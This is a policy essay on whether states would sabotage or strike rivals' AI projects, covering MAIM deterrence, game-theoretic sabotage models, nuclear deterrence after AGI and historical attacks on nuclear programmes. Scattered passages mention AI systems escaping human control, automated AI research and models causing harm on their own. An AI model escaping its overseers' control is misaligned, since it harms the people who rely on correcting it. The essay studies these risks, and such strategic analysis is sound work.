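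Chinese outlets presented the report as a threat. The web portal China.com (2026) put "extremely reckless" in its headline. The phrase resembles a remark by William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who had said it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike China's data centres because of how it might use them in future. Kankan News (2026) relayed Stokes's point about intelligence needs fairly closely, but introduced the report as proof of America's "black hand". Its headline gave an AI expert's view that wild talk of attacking Chinese data centres showed America was getting desperate.

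Stokes's report is evidence that people who advise on American policy now discuss such attacks openly. It is poor evidence of what Washington intends, because Stokes works for a think tank and no longer speaks for the government. If the Pentagon did order the exercise, many Chinese readers would already have heard that Americans want to bomb their data centres.

### What would trigger an attack

Under MAD, a nuclear attack triggers retaliation, and nobody could miss one. MAIM threatens to punish a bid for dominance, but a government has to judge from incomplete evidence whether a rival is making one. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that the nuclear comparison holds, and the lack of a clear trigger is one of the main reasons. A company may train a larger model simply to sell a better product, and outsiders may not be able to see how far the work has gone.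 That lack of visibility is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* in September 2025. The paper focuses on what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation builds a better one. This is a more useful red line than superintelligence because it comes earlier and is defined by how the research is done rather than by how capable the AI is. It also matches the fear behind the threat of preventive action, which is that a small lead could become permanent.

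AI can take over research gradually. A laboratory might let AI write nearly all its code, then choose most of its experiments, while a few people still approve the results. Its government and a rival could then disagree about whether people were still in charge. A red line at full automation would be clear but might come too late. Drawing the line at partial automation would leave time to act, but it would also cover a lot of ordinary work.

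A vague red line can still deter, since a cautious state may stay well short of it. But the state may also think it has not crossed the line when its rival thinks it has. The harm then depends on how the rival first responds, and demanding an explanation or an inspection would do far less harm than sabotage.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A nuclear power that has just suffered a devastating attack has little left to protect, so its threat to retaliate is fairly believable. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the threat in MAIM is instead a preventive attack. The attacker would have to start a conflict while it was still at peace and had much to lose. A rival with nuclear weapons may doubt that anyone would do this.

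Deterrence also requires the rival to back down. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) mostly discusses a case in which the United States leads and China carries out the sabotage. In that case, deterrence succeeds only if China fears American superintelligence enough to act and the United States would rather slow down than defend its project or retaliate. A government that believes it is months away from a decisive advantage may instead move its work to better protected sites and hurry to finish.

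Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker, but acknowledges that this fits the United States less well because private companies make many of the key decisions. A company's directors might fear losing a data centre but give little thought to a war between nuclear powers. Washington would have to pass the threat on to them through regulation or direct control. Delaney expects the government to take a more active role. That would make the threat easier to aim, but also make American AI look more like a state weapon.

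Delaney also suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage the leader, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. China has its own AI industry to lose if the leader retaliates in kind. Threats against data centres, which are central to MAIM, would have less effect on a country with few of them.

A defender of MAIM can answer much of this by pointing to less escalatory actions. A government can interfere with a training run without risking nuclear war, so its threat to do so is easy to believe. But a rival that expects only a few weeks' delay has little reason to give up. The most damaging threats are the hardest to believe, so MAIM depends on there being an intermediate action that is damaging enough to deter the rival and safe enough to carry out.

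### Sabotage as a game

A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own choice. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium. Philip Root's RAND model, described earlier, has one, but in it both sides carry out the sabotage that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

In Root's first game, a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China each choose whether to cooperate or sabotage. The payoffs below are invented but have the same structure, with the American payoff first in each pair.

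| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by sabotaging. If China sabotages, the United States gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by sabotaging. Sabotage is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both sabotage and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

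Sabotage doesn't deter racing in this game, because it happens no matter what the other side does. A threat to attack a rival if it races can restrain that rival only if it comes with a believable promise not to attack if the rival holds back. In the one-round game, neither side would keep that promise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose inspections that could give a government evidence that its rival is holding back, but with these payoffs the government would gain from sabotage even if the evidence were perfect.

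Repeating the game often solves this problem, because players can punish bad behaviour later. Let D again be the weight a government gives to all later years together, compared with this year. If both sides always cooperate, each gets 3 + 3D. If one side sabotages now and the other responds with sabotage for ever, the first side gets 4 this year and 1 a year afterwards, or 4 + D. With D at 10, cooperation is worth 33 and sabotage 14. Cooperation can last if D is above one half.

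Repetition has the opposite effect in Root's model, which includes "wonder weapons". A small addition to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a side that sabotages a cooperating rival has a chance r of getting such a weapon first, and that the weapon is worth 10 a year and ends the rival's ability to punish. Sabotage is then worth 4 + D(1 + 9r). With D at 10, sabotage becomes the better choice once r is above about 21%. Greater patience hardly raises this threshold, which is still only about 22% with D at 100. Patience normally supports cooperation because it makes future punishment matter more, but here it also makes a permanent victory more valuable.

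Root next adds the possibility of preemptive strikes, which makes waiting more dangerous. A government that would like to cooperate has to consider that its rival may have made the same calculation and decided to strike first. The government may then attack out of fear, even if it does not want its own wonder weapon.

In the final version, Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation, or AI that does not do what its makers intended. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. If each side's choice to sabotage in the one-round example adds an expected loss of s to both, perhaps because it makes AI work more secretive and rushed, the advantage of sabotage shrinks from 1 to 1 − s, whatever the rival does. When s is greater than 1, each side does better by cooperating, even if it does not trust the other.

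However, both governments have to believe in the danger. If the United States puts s at 1.5 and China puts it at 0.2, the United States cooperates and China sabotages the US project. The result also depends on sabotage making disaster more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage projects partly because those projects might lose control of their AI. If sabotage prevents such accidents, fear of a shared disaster gives states more reason to sabotage.

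### Escalation

Nuclear strategists have long discussed a "stability-instability paradox", in which two nuclear powers avoid all-out war but feel freer to fight on a small scale because each expects the other to stop in time. *The Jackpot Jinx* argues that MAIM would probably upset this balance because its uncertainty makes miscalculation and destructive conflict more likely. Sabotage of an AI project may begin as a small-scale attack, but the victim may see it as an attempt to settle permanently which side dominates. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

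Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the alternatives to deterrence are dangerous too. If rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance anyway, a government that refuses to discuss red lines still faces sabotage, and the first attack is more likely to come as a surprise. An unrestrained race would risk both war and somebody losing control of a superintelligence.

This reply depends on whether MAIM is already true. Delaney separates the prediction that a MAIM equilibrium will arise from the recommendation that governments make it more stable and more likely, which he calls "normative MAIM". If the prediction is right, clear red lines and agreed limits would reduce an existing danger. If it is wrong, because Beijing or Washington would never have attacked, announcing the threat and building the means to carry it out could create the danger. The nearest evidence is the simulated crises described earlier,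 in which the players disagreed.

The case for Stokes's exercise is stronger than the case for a declared threat. A government can run an exercise in secret, and it can drop the idea of an attack if the exercise shows that officials would not know which facilities mattered, or if every serious attack in the exercise leads to war. But an exercise that assumes intervention and covers only how to carry it out may make officials more comfortable with an attack than the evidence warrants.

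### What an observer would expect to see

A government that adopted Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have to make its threat public, or at least tell its rival, because the threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Officials would probably name a red line, such as fully automated AI research, and say what they would do if a rival crossed it. They might also propose inspections or a hotline, and new data centres might go up in remote places. Remote sites are weak evidence on their own, because companies also build where land and electricity are cheap.

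A government that followed Stokes's advice would leave less visible signs. It might set up an office to track Chinese chips and model performance, or give its intelligence agencies new questions about data centres. Stokes notes that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to collect technological secrets, so a serious effort would need new staff and money, some of which could show up in budgets or job advertisements. A published exercise would be weak evidence of a plan to attack, since RAND already runs such games for outside participants. An exercise that brought together cabinet officials and military commanders and led to new orders would be stronger evidence.

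If Root's one-round game is the better model, sabotage could begin without any of these signs. The first evidence might be an unexplained failure at a data centre, followed by a similar failure in the other country, while both governments kept talking about cooperation.

A government can declare a red line to avoid having to attack or to justify an attack it already wants, and the terms help to show which. If it hopes to deter its rival, it has reason to set a condition the rival can meet and to offer a way to prove compliance. A government that wants a pretext may instead demand something no rival could accept, such as closing all its large data centres within a month.

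## The case that attacks are unlikely and can be made pointless

In a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash accept for the sake of argument that AGI could radically change the balance of power, and still conclude that it probably won't cause a war. They ask how governments would behave if progress continued, leaving aside the technical question of whether AGI is coming. In their view, a government could take AGI entirely seriously and still find an attack a poor way to protect itself.

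### Four variables and two kinds of attack

Burdette and Demelash use four variables, quoted in the newsletter Import AI: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available forms of preventive action, their costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. "Conflict" includes war and any excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger. An attack becomes likely only when all four variables favor it. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, for instance, the country that is behind has time to catch up and much less reason to fight.

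In the worst case, leaders believe that AGI will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force can prevent this without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. Burdette and Demelash write that such leaders "might roll the iron dice". China and the United States would struggle to avoid a general war, because the attacks most likely to stop an AI project are also the most likely to start one.

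Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which the pressure to act could lead to war. They judged war unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

Their variables help explain the difference. A government trying to prevent a monopoly can't be sure that the rival will succeed or that AGI will matter as much as people say, and it has to attack a country with better AI than its own. A government that already has AGI knows what the technology can do. It may also have gained better cyber weapons and defences from it, which make an attack more likely to work and less harmful to the attacker. It has to act quickly, because those advantages shrink as the rival catches up. But it also has less to lose by waiting, since losing a monopoly may only restore rough equality, whereas the country behind may fear for its survival. The finding therefore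 holds only if the better chance of success outweighs the smaller stake.

The low probability applies only to war. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to preventive "attacks" instead of preventive "war" when it says they are likelier to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, but it still calls only war improbable. Sabotage that kills nobody could be fairly common without contradicting either version. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, likewise expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because their costs are obvious, and limited or hidden attacks to be harder.

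Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead to preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's project. Strikes on data centres would mean going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think the same dismissiveness about superintelligence could also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

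### Nuclear deterrence after AGI

James Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues addresses the fear that AGI would let one country dominate all the others. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength mattered most, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Explosive economic growth would therefore help a country much less in a conflict between nuclear powers than it would have before nuclear weapons existed.

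To overcome nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13%. Even if the attacker's chance against each weapon is 99.9%, there is still about an 18% chance that at least one survives. These figures are invented, and a real attacker would not know its odds because it could not rehearse the strike.

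A cyberattack on the defender's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could also disconnect those systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that a missile shield could not stop.

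Fearon objects to discussions that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere at once, and racing to build AGI would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He therefore looks for limits on what AGI could do. It could not predict a general's choice between two plans if the general tossed a coin in private. It could design a weapon, but people would still have to build factories, train soldiers and settle thousands of small disputes before an army could use it. Fearon makes an exception for highly effective mind control, to which he has no answer.

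Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can set such limits. They write that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon's claim is more secure for systems at roughly human level than for vastly more capable ones, although he means it to cover both.

Fearon's argument also leaves two reasons for an attack. AGI could improve a state's chances of a successful first strike until its rival adapts, and he accepts that mutual fear in a crisis could then be dangerous. He also takes no position on whether AI systems could themselves become a threat. A government that fears its rival will lose control of a superintelligence would not be reassured by its own nuclear deterrent.

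### Why China might prefer to follow

If nuclear deterrence holds, coming second is less frightening and can even be attractive. The fast-follower strategy of copying American advances suits a government that expects most of the benefit to come from applying AI. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese official thinking suggest that Beijing takes this view. Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, with no moment of profound disadvantage approaching, and they consider the application and diffusion of AI as important as the strength of the best model.

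Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the leading powers to reach major AI milestones so close together that the first to do so could not reshape the international order. They add that a country with a lead would be less tempted to do anything dramatic with it because it would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last.

China's calm may rest partly on doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. Delaney notes that this doubt seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If the doubters are wrong, they may find out when the United States is already far ahead, and a government that has long expected to catch up could quickly become alarmed.

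A follower also needs something to copy. The Washington think tank IFP recommends tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and helping companies prevent distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It wants to extend the American lead so that the United States has more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. But if these measures work, they also make it harder for China to catch up and give it less reason to wait.

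### Mistaken fear and faster research

Leaders may attack because of mistaken beliefs about AGI. Even if Fearon is correct that no technology will disarm China, a Chinese leader who believes otherwise may still attack, and will not learn of the mistake in time. This is the most serious problem for the view that attacks are unlikely, and Mueller, who supports that view, raises it.

The beliefs that encourage a government to race can also give its rival a reason to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that two assumptions might motivate the United States to race towards superintelligence: that it would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. The same assumptions imply that the race could lead to a great-power war, because a rational rival would have strong reasons to stop the United States from winning. Rendall and colleagues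 quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A Chinese analyst could reasonably cite both as evidence that Washington expects a decisive victory.

AI is now helping to build better AI, which makes it harder to argue that there will be plenty of time. Rendall and colleagues call this self-reinforcing progress an "intelligence explosion". They wrote in October 2026 that it was arguably in its early stages because coding agents had taken on a crucial role in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Mueller, by contrast, wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s,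 and that economies and armies would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely.

The effect of faster AI research on the balance between two countries depends on whether both speed up. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, and AI then doubles the speed of its research but not its rival's. After a year the leader has done 24 months' work at the old pace and the rival 12, so the gap has grown from eight months' work to 20. If both countries double their speed, the gap stays at eight months' work, but the follower can now do that work in four months. Acceleration may therefore help a rival catch up if it can use the leader's released tools or has equally good ones of its own. The rival has much more to fear if the leader keeps its best research systems to itself.

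Faster research does not speed up the work Fearon describes of building factories and training soldiers. So the evidence from 2026 weakens the claim that AI will improve slowly more than it weakens the claim that better AI will turn into power slowly. Software is the main exception, because a new cyber weapon needs no factory. A country that expects a rival to have one soon can't count on years of warning.

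### Mueller's three approaches

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into three approaches: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward". He expects governments to combine them but warns that in some combinations the approaches work against each other.

To protect its AI project, a government can intercept attacks, hide or disguise targets, make them harder to damage, and spread work across sites so that losing one doesn't stop the project. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling any one data centre. If the project can continue as long as one of four sites survives, and the attacks on them succeed or fail independently, the attacker's chance of stopping it falls to 41%. That may be enough to discourage a missile strike, but it will not discourage sabotage when the attacker has almost nothing to lose by trying.

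Protection also requires companies to spend money and slow their work before any attack occurs. They may resist doing so if they don't believe in the threat, and an attacker can look for whatever they have left unprotected. The "preempt" part of this approach means damaging the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. A government that adopts this defensive strategy could therefore end up launching a preventive attack itself, with the same escalation risks it had hoped to avoid.

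The "threaten and respond" approach relies on retaliation. It can be cheaper, since the United States already pays for armed forces that can fight China. Nuclear and conventional forces do much to deter a large attack. To deter a smaller one, the government has to threaten a punishment it would really carry out, and the attacker has to expect to be found out. Leaders can make public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon, but Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to follow through on such threats in the past decade. If a red line is precise, the rival also learns how far it can safely go.

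Mueller also mentions placing likely targets near civilians, so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, by contrast, recommend remote sites. Using civilians to make a government's threats believable exposes them to harm if deterrence fails.

A government using the "reassure and reward" approach tries to make peace more attractive to its rival. Chinese and American companies might develop some AI together or exchange technology. Washington might open parts of its work to inspection, or leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable to show that it does not seek dominance. Mueller thinks this may work better with other countries than with China, at least at first. A reputation changes slowly, and foreign observers will find actions and remarks that fit their existing suspicions. Shared technology may also improve the rival's ability to attack, and either side can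 stop providing the benefits later. Mueller therefore prefers rewards that continue only as long as both sides behave well.

A government can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in better tools for tracing attacks, which make it easier to threaten retaliation and are useful whatever else a government does. He also recommends that the country in the lead avoid exaggerating AGI's military potential. In the United States, however, companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate because it attracts investors, and their claims are heard more widely than the government's.

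### AGI Rideout

Cold War planners spoke of "riding out" a nuclear attack, which meant absorbing the first blow and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, draws on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. It would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

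In AGI Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy for the United States to avoid disaster however AGI arrives and to keep as many options as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or slow anyone down. A country that could withstand a rival's AGI for some years would be less afraid of coming second, and so would have less need to attack the rival's project. Its own project would also be a less tempting target, because an attack would bring less benefit. The strategy doesn't require either government to trust the other.

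Burdette and Demelash also recommend building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if the path to AGI depends on very large computing facilities. Duplicate sites use chips and electricity that could otherwise train a larger model, and a government that thinks it is in a close race may be unwilling to divert them. The protection would also take time to build, and a rival that already feared American AI might attack before it was finished, while the project was still easy to damage.

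Another risk is that countermeasures against the adversary's weapons, such as systems that find hostile submarines or disable hostile networks, may also help their owner strike first. If China concluded that American countermeasures threatened its nuclear forces, AGI Rideout would increase the fear it was meant to reduce. Dispersing and hardening data centres does little to help a country attack another, though a rival may still mistake it for preparation for war.

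### Mutual restraint

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. The promise is part of a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, which also includes better intelligence on foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and broad preparation for harm from AI. The strategy centres on resilience, which includes protecting power and water systems from cyberattack and practising how to keep essential services running when computers fail.

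The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others. If so, no single moment would give a country dominance. Mazarr worries more about a long series of smaller dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen or a model causing serious harm on its own. Sabotaging China's data centres would not protect Americans from most of these dangers.

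Mazarr also disputes the comparison between MAIM and the Cold War balance, which he says was stable because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation. He thinks neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons.

Mazarr accepts that China and the United States don't trust each other enough for promises alone to work. Patell and Guest look for firmer commitments, including "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival. They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models' behaviour, and using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. The United States showed similar restraint at some points in the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for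 the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

Other parts of Resilient Equilibrium could undermine the promise. Beijing may see American investment meant only to keep pace as an attempt to win. Closer surveillance of Chinese laboratories could reduce false fears, but it would also help anyone choosing targets. A side that kept the promise could be caught unprepared if the other secretly prepared sabotage, which is why Mazarr puts more weight on resilience than on trust.

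### What would worry this camp

Mazarr says his view could change if a single, profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence and forced one or both countries to consider strategic defeat. A system that suddenly improved in almost every field would be a warning of this kind, but a slightly larger model or a better score on a few tests would not, since he expects steady progress anyway. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's leading AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. If a laboratory sped up its research in secret, outsiders would not be alarmed until they learned of it.

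Burdette and Demelash's variables suggest watching for changes in what leaders believe. Concern should rise if senior officials start to treat the first country's lead as permanent and conflict with the rival as unavoidable. It should rise further if their advisers tell them an attack could succeed without a general war. Talk of "winning" is much weaker evidence, because politicians also talk this way about ordinary economic competition. In China, a shift in focus from applying AI to reaching AGI first would matter more if the country were also losing its access to foreign chips and models.

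Fearon's argument is a reason to watch nuclear forces. If China or the United States began to doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike, a crisis over Taiwan would become more dangerous, even if the doubt were mistaken. If one country reached AGI alone, the finding about monopolies suggests that its behaviour would be the greater concern, especially if its leaders believed that a rival was about to catch up and that they could still stop it without much harm to their own country.

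## What could be seen before past attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have considered attacking other countries' nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and historians can now read much of what officials wrote as they decided. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons. Attacks that officials considered and then dropped are just as important for identifying warning signs, because an observer can learn little from a sign that appears equally often when no attack follows.

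### The United States and China, 1963–1964

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security assistant, told the head of the CIA that China's nuclear programme and Cuba were the two issues most on Kennedy's mind. Kennedy feared that a nuclear China would upset world politics and endanger the American position in Asia. Burr and Richelson use declassified documents to reconstruct what his officials did about the programme in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

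The Kennedy administration first sought Soviet cooperation against China's nuclear programme. In May 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, proposed a private discussion of the programme to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who complained about American plans for a NATO nuclear force and refused to discuss China. In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev answered that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained".

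American officials then explored acting without the Soviets. On July 31 the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to plan a conventional attack on China's nuclear sites. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington and proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down. That autumn the CIA tried to get a Taiwanese-flown U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou to learn whether the suspected reactor there was running and therefore too dangerous to bomb, but the flight failed. The Joint Chiefs finished their plan in December, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

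Some of this was visible at the time. At a press conference on August 1, 1963, Kennedy spoke of a "menacing situation" and said he would like to take "some steps now" to make a nuclear China less likely. In September and October the well-connected columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that the president and his inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China "by whatever means". So a year before China's first test, a newspaper reader could already have expected an attack. Soviet leaders had better evidence, because Americans had asked them directly. Chinese leaders knew about the spy flights, but Washington would also have sent those just to learn when the test was coming.

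Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did much to weaken the case for attacking China's nuclear programme. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. It might also miss sites that American intelligence had not found, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, raised the subject again with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who implied that he took a Chinese bomb for granted.

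China tested its bomb on October 16. The day before, a senior CIA scientist had forecast a test within six to eight months. Analysts had assumed the bomb would use plutonium and had mistaken the plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the Americans believed was behind schedule. An American attack aimed at the plutonium supply could have missed Lanzhou.

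The public signs were also poorly timed. They were strongest in the autumn of 1963, when planning had barely begun, and Lyndon Johnson said nothing in public about the programme as the test approached. In September 1964 an assistant secretary of state suggested hinting at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected, partly because advance warning could help China foil an attack. A government that has decided to strike has the same reason to keep quiet, so outsiders could not have told from the president's silence in 1964 that he had decided against an attack.

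### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, and a larger battle followed on March 15. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), China meant the ambush to deter Soviet aggression, but Soviet leaders concluded that a country willing to attack a much stronger neighbour might do anything. China had been a nuclear power for less than five years. The CIA thought it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a capable enemy could destroy in a first strike.

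Soviet broadcasts in Mandarin soon drew attention to the power of Soviet nuclear rockets. In June, bomber units moved from the western Soviet Union to Siberia and Mongolia, where they practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. That summer Moscow asked the Communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy how they would react to a nuclear attack on China. In August it announced that a former deputy commander of its nuclear missile forces would take over the military district facing China. On August 13 Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in a border ambush.

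On August 18, 1969, Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy official in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Davydov was a KGB officer under diplomatic cover, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001), a collection of American documents. Later that month American intelligence detected a stand-down of the Soviet air force in the Far East. Air forces often stop routine flying before an attack so that as many aircraft as possible are ready.

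American officials who saw this evidence disagreed about it. An intelligence estimate of August 12 had already put the possibility of a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites at "some chance". In September Secretary of State William Rogers told President Nixon that the odds were "substantially less than fifty-fifty", and that Davydov was unlikely to know what Soviet leaders were planning. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on a memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". The American embassy in Moscow noted that the Soviet government was doing less to prepare its own people than the embassy would expect before a war.

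In 1964 Allen Whiting, a China specialist, correctly interpreted the preparations at China's nuclear test site. The CIA still expected no test until the following year, but Whiting argued that nobody would put up a test tower without planning a test. In August 1969 he told Kissinger that Soviet deployments and political behaviour pointed to a growing probability of attack. He reasoned in much the same way, but from more ambiguous evidence. A test tower has one obvious use, whereas an American military assessment in Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000) explains the doubling of Soviet conventional forces near the border over three years as either a precaution against Chinese adventures or preparation for a preemptive strike.

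The Soviet Union never attacked the nuclear sites. On August 27 CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out foreign Communist governments about a strike, and Chinese leaders began preparing for war. They agreed to border talks in the autumn but feared the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October they left Beijing and put their nuclear forces on full alert. Gerson finds no available evidence that Moscow seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, and concludes that the threats and soundings were probably meant to force China to negotiate. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was trying to intimidate China, testing American reactions to a real plan, or both.

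If Gerson is right, there were many signs because Moscow wanted China to see them, whereas a government planning a surprise attack would have hidden its preparations. Asking Stearman how Washington would respond is consistent with either aim, since a government that really planned to attack would also want to know.

### Israel and Iraq, 1981

Israeli intelligence concluded that the Osirak reactor, which Iraq had bought from France, could produce bombs of the size used on Hiroshima within five years of starting up. French authorities denied that the reactor could be used to make weapons. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister from 1977, regarded an Iraqi bomb as a threat to Israel's survival.

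His government tried milder measures for several years before the raid. It asked France to supply a lower grade of uranium that would be harder to use in a bomb, but in 1978 France agreed to provide highly enriched fuel, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. Israel then leaked damaging information about the reactor to the press and warned that failed diplomacy could bring "other actions", according to the Arms Control Association. On April 6, 1979, explosions hit a French warehouse where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Bombers later attacked the offices of French and Italian suppliers. In June 1980, Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian scientist working for the Iraqi programme, was killed in Paris. French investigators suspected Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, according to Time's *Attack*.

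The first enriched uranium reached Iraq in the summer of 1980. On July 17, Begin called the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, to his home and appealed to Washington to help stop further shipments before it was "too late". Lewis warned his superiors that Israel would probably act alone within six months, according to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*. In December he reported that Israel's military command was pressing Begin hard to attack, and he urged that the incoming Reagan administration be briefed.

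Iran bombed Iraq's nuclear complex before Israel did, on September 30, 1980, a week into the Iran-Iraq war. Two Iranian aircraft did minor damage, and the CIA reported the attack the next day in a bulletin that Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012) reproduces. Unmarked Israeli aircraft photographed the reactor around then, according to *Time*, while Israeli ministers were discussing their own raid.

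Israel attacked on June 7, 1981, destroying the reactor in under two minutes and killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The attack Lewis had predicted came nearly eleven months after his first warning, later than he expected. British files described by Israel National News show that it still surprised Washington and Baghdad. Reagan's officials had lost or dismissed Lewis's reports. Two days after the raid, he wrote of a "gap" in the administration's "institutional memory" in a cable summarised under the title *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (American Embassy Tel Aviv, 1981). According to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, the administration suspended a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel, then softened its response as officials learned how much their predecessors had known.

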